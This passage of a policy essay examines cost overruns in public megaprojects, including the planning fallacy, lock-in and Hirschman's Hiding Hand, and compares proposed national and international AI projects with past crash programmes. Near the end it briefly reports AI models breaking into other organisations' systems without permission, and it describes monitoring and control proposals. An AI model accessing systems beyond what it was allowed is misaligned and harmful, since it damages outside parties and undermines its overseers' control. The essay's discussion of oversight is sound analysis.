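This refutes the claim that one-sided errors prove bias, but as Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge, it does not show that planners are unbiased. Their simulated government chose projects strictly by estimated benefits and costs, whereas some studies of Norway and Sweden have found that benefit-cost ratios had little influence on real choices. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost almost always matters somewhat, and that officials informally discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. The same kind of selection may have occurred among governments considering an atomic bomb. The German army declined to build one because it expected the work to take too long, while Roosevelt went ahead on an estimate that was a fifth of the eventual cost.

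Honest planners can also cause overruns by quoting the most likely cost instead of the average. If a tunnel has a 70 percent chance of costing 100 and a 30 percent chance of hitting bad rock and costing 200, its most likely cost is 100 but its average is 130. A planner who quotes 100 will usually be right, yet such tunnels will overrun by 30 percent on average. Eliasson suspects that early Swedish estimates were made this way, because the most common change in them was close to zero. Quoting the most likely cost can't explain samples in which nearly every project overruns.

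### Projects that grow after approval

Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and other construction researchers put more weight on what happens to a project during planning, when its owners negotiate with funders and neighbours, engineers discover what the ground is like, and the design changes. Love and colleagues argue that a "compulsion to theorize" leads supporters of the planning fallacy to use it to explain almost everything about projects.

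Some projects clearly grew beyond their original plans. Andalib and Mills report that one Norwegian plan to upgrade an old ski jump turned into two new jumps and a large arena. It was among 12 Norwegian projects whose costs rose by about 350 percent on average before construction and about 45 percent during it. Researchers had picked those 12 because their overruns were exceptional, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary projects. In Stuttgart, 16 years passed between the approval of a railway project and the start of construction, and major design changes added greatly to the cost.

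Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2018 that changes of scope cause overruns but are not the root cause. In their account, biased planners underestimate how much a project will have to include, and the cost rises when the missing parts are added later. They think planners know from experience that projects run into poor ground conditions and new requirements, and could allow for this.

Their reply works well when the addition was foreseeable. The builders of a light railway in Los Angeles later added safer level crossings, fences and better pavements, most of which any street-level railway might be expected to need. Promoters sometimes leave such things out deliberately and add them one at a time, which is known as salami tactics. The reply works less well for the ski arena, because if somebody later decided to build something else, the first planners did not misjudge the cost of the upgrade.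 It is also hard to test, since people can say afterwards that planners should have expected almost any surprise.

The evidence for the scope explanation also has a weakness. Of the 108 recent papers that Andalib and Mills reviewed, 61 percent relied on people's perceptions, mostly by asking professionals to rate possible causes of overruns. Project managers are probably more willing to blame a changed design than their own optimism. Records could settle some of this, but Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents usually list, at best, what has changed in a project, and rarely say how much each change cost.

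### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when early commitment to a project prevents its backers from cancelling or changing it, even when better options exist. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, looked for it in two Dutch railways. One was the Betuweroute, a freight line of about 160 km inland from the port of Rotterdam.

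The Dutch government put the line in its national transport plan in 1990, before anyone had properly studied alternatives such as carrying more freight by river. It also made an agreement with Germany about connecting the tracks. In 1992 it began a formal planning procedure, and an official inquiry later found that the Cabinet had intended this to make the decision harder to reverse. Critics kept questioning whether the country needed the line, but politicians feared losing credibility if they changed their minds. Supporters had also counted on private money, and by the time it was clear that none would come, the project was too far along to abandon.

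The Dutch parliament formally decided to build both railways in 1996, but Cantarelli and colleagues think the real decision was made in 1992. The Betuweroute overran its 1996 estimate by 13 percent and its 1992 estimate by 65 percent. The other railway, a high-speed line towards Belgium, overran its estimates for the same years by 110 percent and 404 percent. The choice of 1992 is the researchers' judgement, and two cases can't show how common lock-in is. Some of the signs of lock-in they looked for, such as politicians defending an earlier decision, would also appear in a project that deserved to continue.

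Lock-in explains why nobody acts when the estimate rises, though not why the first estimate was low. Eliasson argues that it also pushes costs up. A town council or landowner whose consent the project needs can demand expensive extras once everyone knows the government won't cancel. Project managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design as long as they stay below the estimate. Promoters also have more reason to lie, since a false figure only has to be believed until the government commits.

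### Evidence and remedies

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Forecasters' private estimates are also too low, even when they gain nothing from approval | Uplifts, which raise estimates by the average past overrun |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Private estimates are higher than published ones | Penalties and independent checks |
| Winner's curse | Rejected projects would have cost less than their estimates | Uplifts for the total budget, and better estimates before choosing |
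| Scope changes | The original design would have cost about what planners expected | Separate approval for each addition |
| Lock-in | Governments continue after large increases that would have led them to reject the project at the start | Later decisions with real chances to stop |

Private estimates sometimes survive in archives. NASA's own analyses put the chance of meeting its target date for the Gateway module below 1 percent, so optimism can't explain why the agency kept that date. Evidence on rejected projects is much harder to get. Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that needs data only on finished projects. Under certain assumptions, selection should produce smaller forecasting errors among the projects that turn out best.

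An uplift can correct a budget without improving the choice of projects. In the invented example, adding 25 percent turns the estimates of 80 and 120 into 100 and 150. A government that builds the cheapest half will choose the same projects but set aside the right amount of money. If it still approves only projects estimated at below 100, it will build nothing. Uplifts can improve the choice when they differ between types of project, for example by adding more to railways than to roads. They work less well against a dishonest promoter, who can lower the original estimate to offset the uplift.

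In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues called for financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. Penalties make sense for lying, but in the invented example they would fall on the honest planners who happened to guess 80. A fair system would have to judge all of a forecaster's estimates, including those for projects the government turned down. Otherwise forecasters would protect themselves by padding every figure. Norway instead had outsiders check estimates before approval, and Eliasson cites research showing that this greatly reduced overruns. That success doesn't show what caused the overruns, because outside reviewers can correct both optimistic and dishonest estimates.

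Eliasson thinks the cause of low budgets matters less than having the chance to cancel projects. He wants governments to investigate more projects than they can afford to carry out and drop the worst as estimates improve. He also wants them to say publicly that including a project in the plan doesn't guarantee it will go ahead, and to name the projects that would replace any they cancel, so that somebody visibly gains from a cancellation. This would help under most of the explanations for low budgets, although a determined promoter could still hide costs until after the last checkpoint.

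Waiting for better estimates also takes years and costs money. Groves thought the war left no time to wait, so he built the Manhattan Project's factories before their processes were ready. A government that starts a crash programme likewise commits most of the money while its estimates are least reliable.

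## Hirschman's Hiding Hand: whether underestimating difficulty helps

An accurate estimate can stop a project that would have been worth doing. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project's leaders might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the trouble with it, and that Roosevelt might have balked at the $2 billion cost. In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that this kind of ignorance is often useful, because people start worthwhile projects when they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions they had not known they were capable of. He called this the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

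### A paper mill without bamboo

Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to make pulp and paper from the region's bamboo forests. In about the mill's seventh year, the bamboo variety that supplied 85 percent of its raw material flowered and died, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years. The dead bamboo fell apart when workers floated it downriver, and new shoots would take years to grow. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages all over the province, cut other timber and began research on faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

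Hirschman argued that people can't count on ideas they haven't had yet, so they underestimate their ability to solve problems. Underestimating the problems by about the same amount cancels this out. Suppose planners could overcome 100 units of trouble but believe they could manage only 60. If they foresee that a project will bring 90 units, they refuse it, although they could have finished it. If they expect only 50, they start it and succeed. But if they also expect only 50 from a project that brings 150, they start one they can't finish. Whether ignorance helps overall depends on how many projects of each kind there are and what they are worth.

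Hirschman thought the trouble should also come late, after people have committed too much money and prestige to walk away. A scheme to grow peanuts in East Africa had problems early, and administrators abandoned it after a few years. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda had similar early problems, but its managers built power lines to new customers, including some in Kenya, and eventually needed more capacity. Hirschman admitted that the station might still have been a bad investment. Eliasson would call this inability to walk away lock-in, and he distrusts it because it keeps bad projects alive, whereas Hirschman valued it because it forces people to look for solutions.

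He also described how promoters hide difficulties. One method, which he called "pseudo-imitation", is to present a new project as a copy of a famous success. For years after the Second World War, promoters of river schemes from Brazil to Iran advertised them as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American development programme, although river valleys differ greatly. Calling an AI programme a new Manhattan Project can hide its difficulties in the same way.

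### Eleven projects that had lasted

Hirschman drew the idea from 11 projects on four continents that the World Bank had financed. He required each to have operated for several years, which excluded projects that had collapsed early. He came close to acknowledging this survivorship bias when he wrote that the Hiding Hand had been at work in many of the ventures "that do survive".

John Sawyer, the economic historian whose work inspired Hirschman, found that low cost estimates had helped to launch great American ventures of the early nineteenth century. But like Hirschman, he was looking at ventures that had succeeded.

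Hirschman was also looking for good news. Flyvbjerg's 2016 critique, *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, draws on a biographer's study of Hirschman's field notes. Many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him their projects had failed. He admitted privately that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", but he didn't tell his readers.

Some of the successes did not last. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, points out that even one of Hirschman's defenders calls the paper mill "a disastrous development failure", and that several of the other projects failed shortly after Hirschman finished his study.

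### Comparing benefits with costs

Flyvbjerg's 2016 critique also included the first systematic test of the principle. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, cost overruns should usually come with even larger benefit overruns. A German light railway between Karlsruhe and Bretten fits this pattern. It cost 78 percent more than planned, and its benefits were 158 percent above the forecast.

Most projects did not fit Hirschman's pattern. Flyvbjerg used the same public works that he later studied with Bester, of which 327 had figures for both costs and benefits. On average, they cost 1.53 times their estimates and delivered 0.89 times their forecast benefits. A project with those ratios would need forecast benefits of at least $1.72 per dollar of estimated cost to break even.

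Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, found that benefits outran costs in 22 percent of the 327 projects. They attributed the other 78 percent to a "Malevolent Hiding Hand", which hides both the difficulties and people's inability to overcome them. Projects that fit Hirschman's version were a minority in all eight project types. Their share was highest among bridges, at 38 percent, but the sample included only 16 bridges.

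These shares measure how often projects beat their forecasts, whereas Hirschman wanted to know whether the projects had been worth starting. A project that met both forecasts exactly counts as malevolent, because its benefit overrun was no larger than its cost overrun. A project that planners expected to return $2 per dollar also counts as malevolent if its costs ran 50 percent over forecast and its benefits 40 percent over, even though it still returned $1.87 per dollar. A project that came in under budget with the expected benefits counts as a case of Hirschman's Hiding Hand, although nobody had underestimated its difficulty.

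Flyvbjerg also tested Hirschman's belief that planners learn from such experiences. He found no fall in cost overruns over time among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011. This is weaker evidence against Hirschman, because inexperienced planners keep replacing those who have learned.

### What Hirschman claimed

In 2018 the journal *World Development* published three replies. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objected to judging qualitative work by large-sample statistics. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, conceded that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought Flyvbjerg too quick to dismiss it. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man, of reducing a principle about creativity to a comparison of costs and benefits, and of treating project management as a "black box".

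Part of the dispute is whether Hirschman was describing a possibility or a law. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, told Flyvbjerg in March 2015, before they published their test, that Hirschman was offering a mechanism and "not a testable hypothesis". Flyvbjerg's answer relies heavily on the word "typically", which Hirschman used in the book version of his essay. But in that sentence Hirschman says that people typically take on new tasks because the tasks look easy, not that they typically succeed. In the essay, he writes that people who are stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed".

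Still, Hirschman suggested that he might have found "a general principle of action", so it is fair to check how general it is. Defending him by saying that he described only a possibility also makes the idea much less useful. Everyone in the debate, including Flyvbjerg, agrees that the Hiding Hand sometimes operates, but a government deciding whether to correct its estimates needs to know how often it does.

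Flyvbjerg answered the complaint about creativity by noting that solving a problem either lowers a project's costs or raises its benefits, so his figures already reflect that creativity. This is mostly right, but we can't use the figures to separate ingenuity from luck, as when a town happens to grow quickly beside a new road.

### Benefits that come late

Ika also objected that Flyvbjerg mostly used figures from the first year of operation and so ignored benefits over a project's whole life. Flyvbjerg replied that projects with a poor first year usually stay disappointing. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, for example, it had only 45 percent of the train passengers its planners had forecast for the first year.

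His answer on wider economic effects is a good one for roads and railways. He cited a review of transport projects which found that these effects, where they exist at all, typically add 10 to 20 percent to the benefits. Adding 20 percent would raise the average benefit ratio from 0.89 to only 1.07, still far below the cost ratio of 1.53.

The objection is stronger for dams. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, examined 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. They valued each dam's electricity over 40 years at what it would have cost to generate the same amount with fossil fuels. On average, the dams cost about 1.5 times their estimates but delivered about 1.8 times their forecast benefits. The dams in Flyvbjerg's data delivered 0.89 times their forecast benefits.

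Fourteen of the 43 dams went well over budget but were still worth more than they cost, for a combined gain of $11.3 billion. Another nine went well over budget and lost a combined $2.3 billion. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the gain to the ingenuity of the project managers, but they did not measure ingenuity. Their method assigns a dam a higher value when fuel prices rise, so some of the benefit may have come from expensive oil. They also warn that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most funders do, so dams in general may do worse.

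### Ika's survey

Ika collected his own data by asking World Bank supervisors to recall a finished or nearly finished project and rate it on a seven-point scale, which gave him 161 projects. He counted a project as a case of the Hiding Hand if its management had failed but the project had succeeded, and as a case of the planning fallacy if both had failed. About 21 projects fit the Hiding Hand and five fit the planning fallacy.

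Flyvbjerg called these findings "methodological artifacts". He objected, among other things, that Ika had treated scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, which would produce more successes than failures even if people answered at random. He is right about this bias, but it is too small to explain Ika's result. Random answers would put about 24 percent of projects in the first group and 18 percent in the second, a ratio of 4 to 3, whereas Ika found about 4 to 1.

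His other complaint is much more damaging. The supervisors judged projects from memory and had reasons to remember them favorably. NASA's contractors would probably also have rated their own work on the Space Launch System quite well.

| Study | Projects | How it judged benefits | Fit Hirschman | Fit the planning fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 | Mostly first-year use against forecast | 22% | 78% |
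| Ika | 161 | Supervisors' ratings | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 | Value of 40 years of electricity against cost | 33% | 21% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study defined the two groups differently. In the two smaller studies, many projects fit neither group, usually because they had stayed near their budgets and succeeded. None of the three studies found that Hirschman's pattern applied to most projects.

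### The good projects that nobody started

All three studies also leave out projects that were never built, and better data on benefits would not fix this. The omission matters because Hirschman's claim is partly about projects that accurate estimates would have prevented. When a government rejects a dam because an engineer accurately estimated its cost, there are no results to show whether the dam would have been a waste of money or a great success.

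Correcting cost estimates but not benefit estimates could create more of these missing projects. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $120 million. An official who knows that dams overrun raises the cost estimate to $150 million, and the government rejects the project. If the benefits would have been 1.8 times the forecast, the average in the World Bank sample, they would have come to $216 million, and the dam would have been well worth building. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins therefore oppose raising cost estimates without also examining benefits. For the railways in Flyvbjerg's data, whose benefits fell well short of forecasts, correcting both estimates would usually make a project look even worse.

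To find out how many good projects are deterred by accurate estimates, researchers would need records of rejected proposals, or a comparison of similar governments whose forecasts differ in accuracy. Apollo is one project that a high estimate did not deter. Congress funded it even though Webb had nearly tripled his staff's figure.

The share of projects that succeed also doesn't show whether underestimating difficulty helps, since a few very large gains can outweigh many losses. Flyvbjerg tested for this and concluded that the failures in his data, which were more numerous, did outweigh the successes. But his test compared ranks, so an enormous success would have counted for little more than a large one. That matters more for a new technology, which might be an enormous success, than for roads, which rarely are.

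Even then, a government can take the gamble knowingly, by stating the likely cost and the odds and funding the project anyway because success would be worth so much. Promoters often prefer to hide the cost. When a San Francisco bus and rail terminal went about $300 million over budget in 2013, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that the first budget for such projects is "really just a down payment", and that nothing would be approved if people knew the real cost. In Hirschman's account, planners fool themselves, whereas the promoters Brown describes know the real cost and hide it from the public, who pay it. Promoters can hide the cost of a bad project as easily as that of a good one.

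Hirschman did not want governments to keep relying on ignorance. He called it a crutch for people who had not yet learned to take risks knowingly, and warned that they would have to be "rather lucky" to be lured into problems they could solve. He hoped that describing the self-deception would help planners give it up.

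## Proposed national and international AI projects compared with the past cases

Hirschman hoped planners would learn to gamble knowingly. Governments that want to do so with AI can choose from at least five project designs, which differ most in how many separate teams would keep working.

### One American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading companies will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site, and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. The companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This is mainly a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option. He doesn't expect the government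 to do it well, and recalls how slowly it started on the atomic bomb.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each predetermined increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of the dangerous abilities on a list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

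Her design includes checks that had no equivalent in the Manhattan Project. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts, given legal powers by Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model. Other units would audit the project, follow rivals' progress, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and limit how far AI systems may speed up their own development. She also wants the leaders to keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly.

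### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines, is the most recent crash programme that people cite as a success. The government launched it in May 2020 and aimed for 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three techniques, and paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, much as Groves built factories before their processes were ready. Pfizer took no development money, but it had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Regulators authorised it that December, seven months after the programme's launch. The fastest previous new vaccine, against mumps, took about four years.

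The programme missed some of its targets. Officials had expected to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. The budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion during the year, partly because the government ordered more doses. American regulators authorised three of the six vaccines by February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two. The programme could withstand those two failures because the government had backed several vaccines at once.

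Warp Speed also started from good science, since researchers had studied related viruses for years and knew which protein to target. Its trials gave clear answers within months because so many people were catching the disease. Other vaccine drives went worse. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. In 1997 President Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and called for an HIV vaccine within ten years, but there was still no vaccine when the deadline passed.

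The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* recommends that model after a forecasting exercise that ruled out a "Manhattan Project 2.0" under the current administration. Under its proposal, the government would act as a security partner, protecting private laboratories from foreign spies. SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposed several AGI "moonshots" at once in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. It also proposed a government computing cluster on a military base, under a general, as in Warp Speed.

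### A CERN for AI, or a world monopoly

Since at least 2018, European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory funded by many countries where academics could do research that only large companies can now afford. If members paid cash into a common budget, as CERN's do, the laboratory could buy its own chips rather than divide the supply of components among its members, as ITER does, though each member might still want a data centre at home.

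In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This goes much further than CERN, which never needed a ban on rivals because a bigger accelerator in Texas would not have endangered anyone. The consortium would depend on verification, since one secret project elsewhere could defeat its purpose.

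### How much computing power the money could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that an American national project could, by the end of 2027, train a model using 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. By their estimate, this would be roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

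Their first method starts from $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent of it going on hardware. A dollar spent on the H100, an Nvidia chip, buys 2.2 × 10^10 calculations a second, and they assume that this improves by 30 percent a year. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A final factor of two allows for less precise arithmetic, which is faster:

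0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

Their second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. It gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 calculations.

The first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, the share that all of NASA received at its peak. That is twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 percent, which Berg and Ho put at $122 billion today. Under their other assumptions, $122 billion buys only 6 × 10^28 calculations. Apollo alone also peaked at 0.4 percent in Stine's figures, so the lower sum is the better match for both projects.

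The second method needs hardly any public money, because it assumes that American companies would be buying about $230 billion of hardware a year anyway. The government would contribute mainly by making them pool it. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

They think electricity would not be the main obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, that heavy buying could raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run. They also assume ample money and political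 support, which the Superconducting Super Collider and Constellation did not have for long. They estimate how many calculations the project could perform, but not whether these would produce AGI that anyone could control.

### What governments have started

Trump's Genesis Mission is the closest US equivalent to a national AI project, but it is much smaller than these plans. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reported in November that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. The combined total, about $7.5 billion, is roughly 6 percent of what the United States would spend in one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

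Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended at most about $468 million for work on the mission. The department is running on a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it is "a decade-long endeavor" and cannot succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Webb had the same worry about Apollo, but he had asked for the money at the start.

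The Genesis Mission chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. According to the Department of Energy, universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. By October the total had reached 297, including 12 larger awards worth a combined $159 million, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of those 12 teams will build a computer model of an experimental fusion device, and another will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements. These are sensible uses of AI in research, and the other projects can continue if a few fail, but none is an attempt to build AGI.

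On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with him that creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others, but has no budget or statutory authority.

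Aschenbrenner forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as frightening demonstrations of AI convinced officials that they needed a state project. Some frightening incidents have happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures and sums up its terms as "police yourselves". Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, but so far alarm has led to self-regulation, not a state project.

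Europe's newer programme is EFAI, a public-private research initiative that the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which will work on the most advanced models and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial funding of over €1 billion is about what the European Union planned to spend on the Human Brain Project, and roughly 1 percent of a year's spending at Manhattan scale. The laboratory cannot outspend the American companies, so its success will depend on choosing its research well.

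The European Union is also planning very large data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the call for bids in July. The European Commission had earlier likened the plan to a CERN for AI, but CERN's scientists choose and build experiments together, whereas a gigafactory provides computing power for other people's projects. The United States and China have no joint AGI project.

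### Six features of the past programmes

The next table compares five programmes that succeeded with six that failed, were cancelled or found little use. It shows whether each had a goal that outsiders could check, a single customer who would pay for the result, lasting priority, a known scientific basis, several approaches under way at once, and backers who could stop it.

| Programme | Testable end point | One paying customer | Sustained priority | Known science | Parallel approaches | Ability to stop |
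|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | | | | | | |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Did not** | | | | | | |
| Soviet Moon landing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
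| Iraqi bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Sustained priority best separates the successful programmes from the unsuccessful ones, since all five successes had it and only two of the six others did. But success probably explains some of that priority, because politicians lose patience with a programme that is going badly. A testable goal and known science look necessary but not sufficient. Four of the six unsuccessful programmes had both, and the two that lacked known science were the early attempts to build intelligent machines.

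Parallel approaches do not distinguish the successful projects from the failed ones, which weakens the case for crediting them with the Manhattan Project's success. They help when planners don't know which route will work and at least one route is ready. Apollo's engineers mostly did not need them, and in Strategic Computing no route was ready. The ability to stop a project limits the losses if it fails but does little to improve its odds of success.

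These judgements are rough, and knowing how a programme ended tends to influence how people score it. The counts come from eleven hand-picked cases, so they can't be treated as odds.

### How the AI designs compare

| Design | Testable end point | One paying customer | Sustained priority | Known science | Parallel approaches | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Partly | Yes | While alarm lasts | Partly | Few | Weak |
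| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Partly | Yes | While alarm lasts | Partly | In safety research | Strong on paper |
| Warp Speed for AI | If the order defines a product | Yes | Short | Partly | Many | Strong |
| CERN for AI | Weak | If members pay cash | Strong | Partly | Possible | Weak |
| Joint AGI project | Partly | Several governments | Needs lasting agreement | Partly | Few | Depends on the treaty |

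All five designs get "partly" for science because developers know fairly well how to make models more capable, but keeping control of a system smarter than people is still an unsolved problem. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it an open research problem, and it may not be solvable within a few years. The physicists of 1942 also had much to learn, but if their bomb had failed, it would just not have exploded.

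AGI is also a poor end point, since people disagree about what would count. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints help somewhat, because testing a model for a particular dangerous ability is easier than testing whether it is AGI. A CERN for AI would be a permanent laboratory with no end point. That is normal for research, but it makes the Moon landing, which was a defined goal, a poor argument for the laboratory's budget.

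Warp Speed for AI does best in the table, but only if the government can say what it wants to buy. A vaccine order names a product that regulators can test. AI companies already have plenty of customers, so they don't need a public order to build more capable models. The approach looks more useful for things that few customers would pay for. For example, a government could promise $500 million for a method that reliably finds dangerous behaviour hidden in test models. Several teams could try, and the government would pay only for one that worked.

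### The case for a state project

Private companies find the security argument hardest to answer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Aschenbrenner thinks that China could otherwise copy whatever American companies build, so their lead would be worth nothing. But a government could protect several companies without merging them, as the Washington Examiner article proposes.

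The coordination argument supports a merger more directly. Three companies that would all prefer to spend six months on safety tests may each skip them because they fear the others will. A single project could use part of its lead over China to slow down, as Aschenbrenner suggests. An agreement or law that bound all three companies would also solve this problem, but he doubts that regulation could keep up when the situation changes every week.

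Companies also have reason to spend too little on safety, because they pay for precautions while most of the benefit goes to others. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Governments have also gone ahead despite warnings, as NASA did when it launched Challenger, but a public project could fund safety research that earns nothing.

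The last argument is that the stakes make an overrun tolerable. Suppose a $600 billion project ends up costing $1.2 trillion. If it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by two percentage points, it prevents $2 trillion of damage on average and is still worth doing. This is a good answer to people who object to an AI project only because megaprojects overrun. But if the project instead raises the chance of disaster by two points, it adds $2 trillion of damage on average to what the public has already spent, and finishing within budget would hardly matter. Most of the disagreement about a state project is therefore about whether it would make a disaster more or less likely.

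### Racing, secrecy and the loss of rivals

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that pursuing a national project would be unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt advanced AI development and then to use them. They compare an American project with light regulation like today's, and rate the risks as follows:

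| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgement, and they favour a third option. But they concede that the project would centralise safeguards and leave fewer copies of dangerous models in circulation. Their worry about war has wide support. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed a Manhattan-style push for AGI because it could lead to conflict between the superpowers. Schmidt's own think tank had proposed its moonshots to Trump's transition team. Aschenbrenner replies that China will race whatever America does. He may be right, but the Americans of 1942 were just as sure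 that Germany was racing, when it had already given up. The risk of repeating that mistake would be reason enough to have the unit that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for tracking rivals.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. The public knows about the break-ins by AI models because the companies disclosed them, and a classified project would have good reasons to keep similar incidents secret. It would also let fewer outside researchers examine its models. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of officials had a say in policy, so few people could object to the cost or the change of target. A project can guard its model weights closely and still report accidents to Congress, but security officials would probably press it to keep the accidents secret too.

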